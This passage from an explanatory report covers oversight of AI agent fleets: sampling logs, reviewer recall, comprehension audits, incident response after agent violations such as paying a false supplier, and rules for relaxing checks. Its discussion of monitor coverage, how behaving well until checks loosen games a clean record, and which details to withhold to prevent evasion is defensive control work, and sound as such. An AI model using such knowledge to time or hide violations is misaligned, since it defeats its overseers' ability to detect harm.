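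Inspection effort rose faster as the goal amount got smaller. According to their fitted equation, lowering the goal amount from 75 to 25 kg added about 110 person-days of inspection a year, while raising it to 125 kg removed only about 26. A typical plant needed 252 person-days, of which only 82 went on verifying material. Most of the rest went on planning, travel, checking records and evaluating results. A fleet's review budget also has to cover work other than reading logs, such as making planted cases and investigating violations.

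These rankings depend on the ranges Mullen and Reardon chose and on the one type of plant they studied. For a fleet, reviewers' recall is the nearest counterpart to the inspector's measurement errors. Raising recall from 0.4 to 0.8 improves detection as much as doubling the number of random checks.

### Auditing what people understand

Sampling can also test whether people still understand the work that agents do for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that develop advanced AI. An auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and asks the people responsible to explain it in a meeting of about 90 minutes. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. For each important part, at least one of them must be able to explain it, but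 they don't have to explain model behavior that no one in the field understands.

The same formula gives the number of audits. If the people responsible would fail on 25% of the pieces of research, 17 random audits a quarter have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). At a failure rate of 5%, the same 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% would take 90. Seventeen audits are enough because the aim is to notice a widespread loss of understanding, not one badly understood experiment.

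The 99% chance also depends on auditors always recognising a lack of understanding. If they recognised it 80% of the time, 17 audits would have a 98% chance of revealing a failure. People could prepare answers in advance, so Bodkin and colleagues want audits at short notice, with questions about what the team understood when it approved the work.

Auditors would choose some pieces of research at random and others at their discretion, because a piece is important or new, or because there are signs that nobody reviewed it carefully. They could drop a discretionary audit after a first look at the evidence, but would have to complete every random one. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to report the two kinds separately. The calculation above applies only to the random audits, so if eight of the 17 were random, those eight would have a 90% chance of including a failure at the 25% rate. The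 discretionary audits might find a failure sooner, but their failure rate would be a poor estimate of the rate in the rest of the company's research.

If a piece of research failed an audit, its development and the release of anything that depends on it would stop until the team had corrected the problem. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release and have to withdraw affected releases. If the meeting didn't take place in time, work would pause until it did, which removes the incentive to avoid an audit by being unavailable.

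Nobody has tried the method at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is about 45 auditor hours per audit, compared with 15 minutes to review one of the fleet's logs.

### What should follow a violation?

In the fleet's 4,000-check plan, finding even one violation is serious in any group. Reviewers read a fifth of the payment runs, so one violation there suggests about five in total, or 100 points of harm. They read about one in 900 read-only runs, so one violation there suggests about 900 in total, or 90 points. The estimate for code-changing runs is also about 90 points. These estimates are very uncertain. If reviewers find one violation among the payment runs, the 95% upper limit is 21 violations, or 420 points.

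The first response is to stop further harm by suspending the agent or removing its permissions. Reviewers can then read the agent's other runs from that week, which takes about 50 hours.

Next they look for a shared cause. Suppose the agent paid a false supplier after using a faulty search tool, and 2,000 payment runs used the same tool that week. Reading another 279 of those runs, chosen at random, would take about 70 hours. If the fault had caused violations in 1% of the runs, and reviewers caught every violation in the runs they read, they would have a 95% chance of finding a second one. If reviewers can describe the fault precisely, a program can search all 1,000,000 logs for it. That search should include earlier weeks and any logs that the monitors don't cover.

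If the cause could affect other agents and reviewers can't rule it out quickly, the organisation should suspend the whole group of runs that might share it. This may include every payment run, so someone on duty needs the authority to suspend them all. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another 2.5 hours. The fleet would complete about 150 payment runs in that time.

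A large incident can also produce more flags than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of 5,000 extra flags, which would take about two years to clear at 50 a week, though they acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency. Suspending agents gives reviewers time to catch up because it stops new flags as well as new harm.

### When can checks be relaxed?

Factories have long had formal rules for changing how much they inspect. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets normal, tightened and reduced levels of inspection. The table shows the standard's rules and how an organisation might adapt them for a group of runs.

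| Change | Rule in the 1989 standard | Possible rule for a group of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two of five or fewer batches in a row | Reviewers confirm one serious violation |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five batches in a row | The organisation has corrected the cause, and five weeks are clean |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors accept ten batches in a row with few defects, and production is steady | Ten weeks are clean, with the same models and tools and no fall in measured recall |
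| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one batch, or production becomes irregular | Reviewers find one violation, or a model, tool or permission changes |
| Stop | Inspectors reject five batches under tightened inspection | The cause remains unknown after a set time |

Other standards have similar rules for relaxing inspection. *MIL-STD-1916*, another US military standard, lets inspectors return from tightened to normal inspection only after the manufacturer has corrected the cause of the defects. It also requires a satisfactory quality system before inspectors reduce their checks. Under the international standard, a score must reach 30 before inspection can be reduced, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*.

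The fleet needs stricter rules for tightening inspection because these standards mainly control ordinary defects in a long series of batches. The Department of Defense warns that its sampling plans don't suit defect rates of a few parts per million, which is the rate when five payment runs in 1,000,000 are bad.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose reviewers make 3,000 random checks a week with a recall of 0.8 and find nothing for ten weeks. They can then be 95% confident that violations did less than about 460 points of harm over the ten weeks, or an average of 46 a week. If managers then halve the checks, the chance of detecting 100 points of harm in a week falls from 48% to 27%. A supplier that knows checks are halved after ten clean weeks could behave well until then and cheat in the eleventh.

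The record may also be clean because reviewers have become less attentive. An organisation that relaxes its checks should therefore keep sending reviewers planted cases. It should also keep enough random checks in every group to deter anyone who might respond to them.

People relax their supervision informally as well. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, its coding agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of employee interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less makes sense if an agent needs less help, but success at difficult tasks doesn't show that rare violations have become rarer, so it isn't a reason to read fewer randomly sampled logs.

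### What should the organisation publish?

An outsider can't judge a plan from a statement that the organisation "monitors all agents" or "reviews 4,000 runs a week". GovAI's recommendations, described earlier, cover how much a company monitors and what happens to planted cases. To calculate a detection probability and see whether the plan is working, an outsider would also need:

- the goal amount, its time limit and the harm assigned to each group of runs
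- the number of runs in each group, and how many random checks reviewers planned and completed
- how the organisation draws the sample, and how many logs were missing
- the number of planted cases behind each recall figure, and how the organisation made them
- the false-positive rate, the number of alarms and how many are still waiting for review
- the violations from random checks, separately from those the monitors flagged
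- every change to the goal, the harm weights or the level of checking, with the reason

If the organisation reports that it read 1,999 of 10,000 payment runs with a recall of 0.8, an outsider can calculate that the organisation had about a 58% chance of finding at least one of five violations. The outsider can then reject a claim that the chance was 95%.

Pistillo and colleagues propose planting faults across all the agents' activity, including the parts that monitors don't cover, and reporting the share that both monitors and people miss. Other fields already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that airport screeners examine. Reviewers who suspect a test may catch more faults than they usually would, so *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends mixing planted errors into reviewers' normal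 work and measuring how many they catch under their usual load.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report the time from an agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. If AI agents resolve some flags without a person, the company should report those separately. The company can publish its sampling rates but withhold which runs it will draw and exactly what its monitors look for, since those details could help someone avoid detection.
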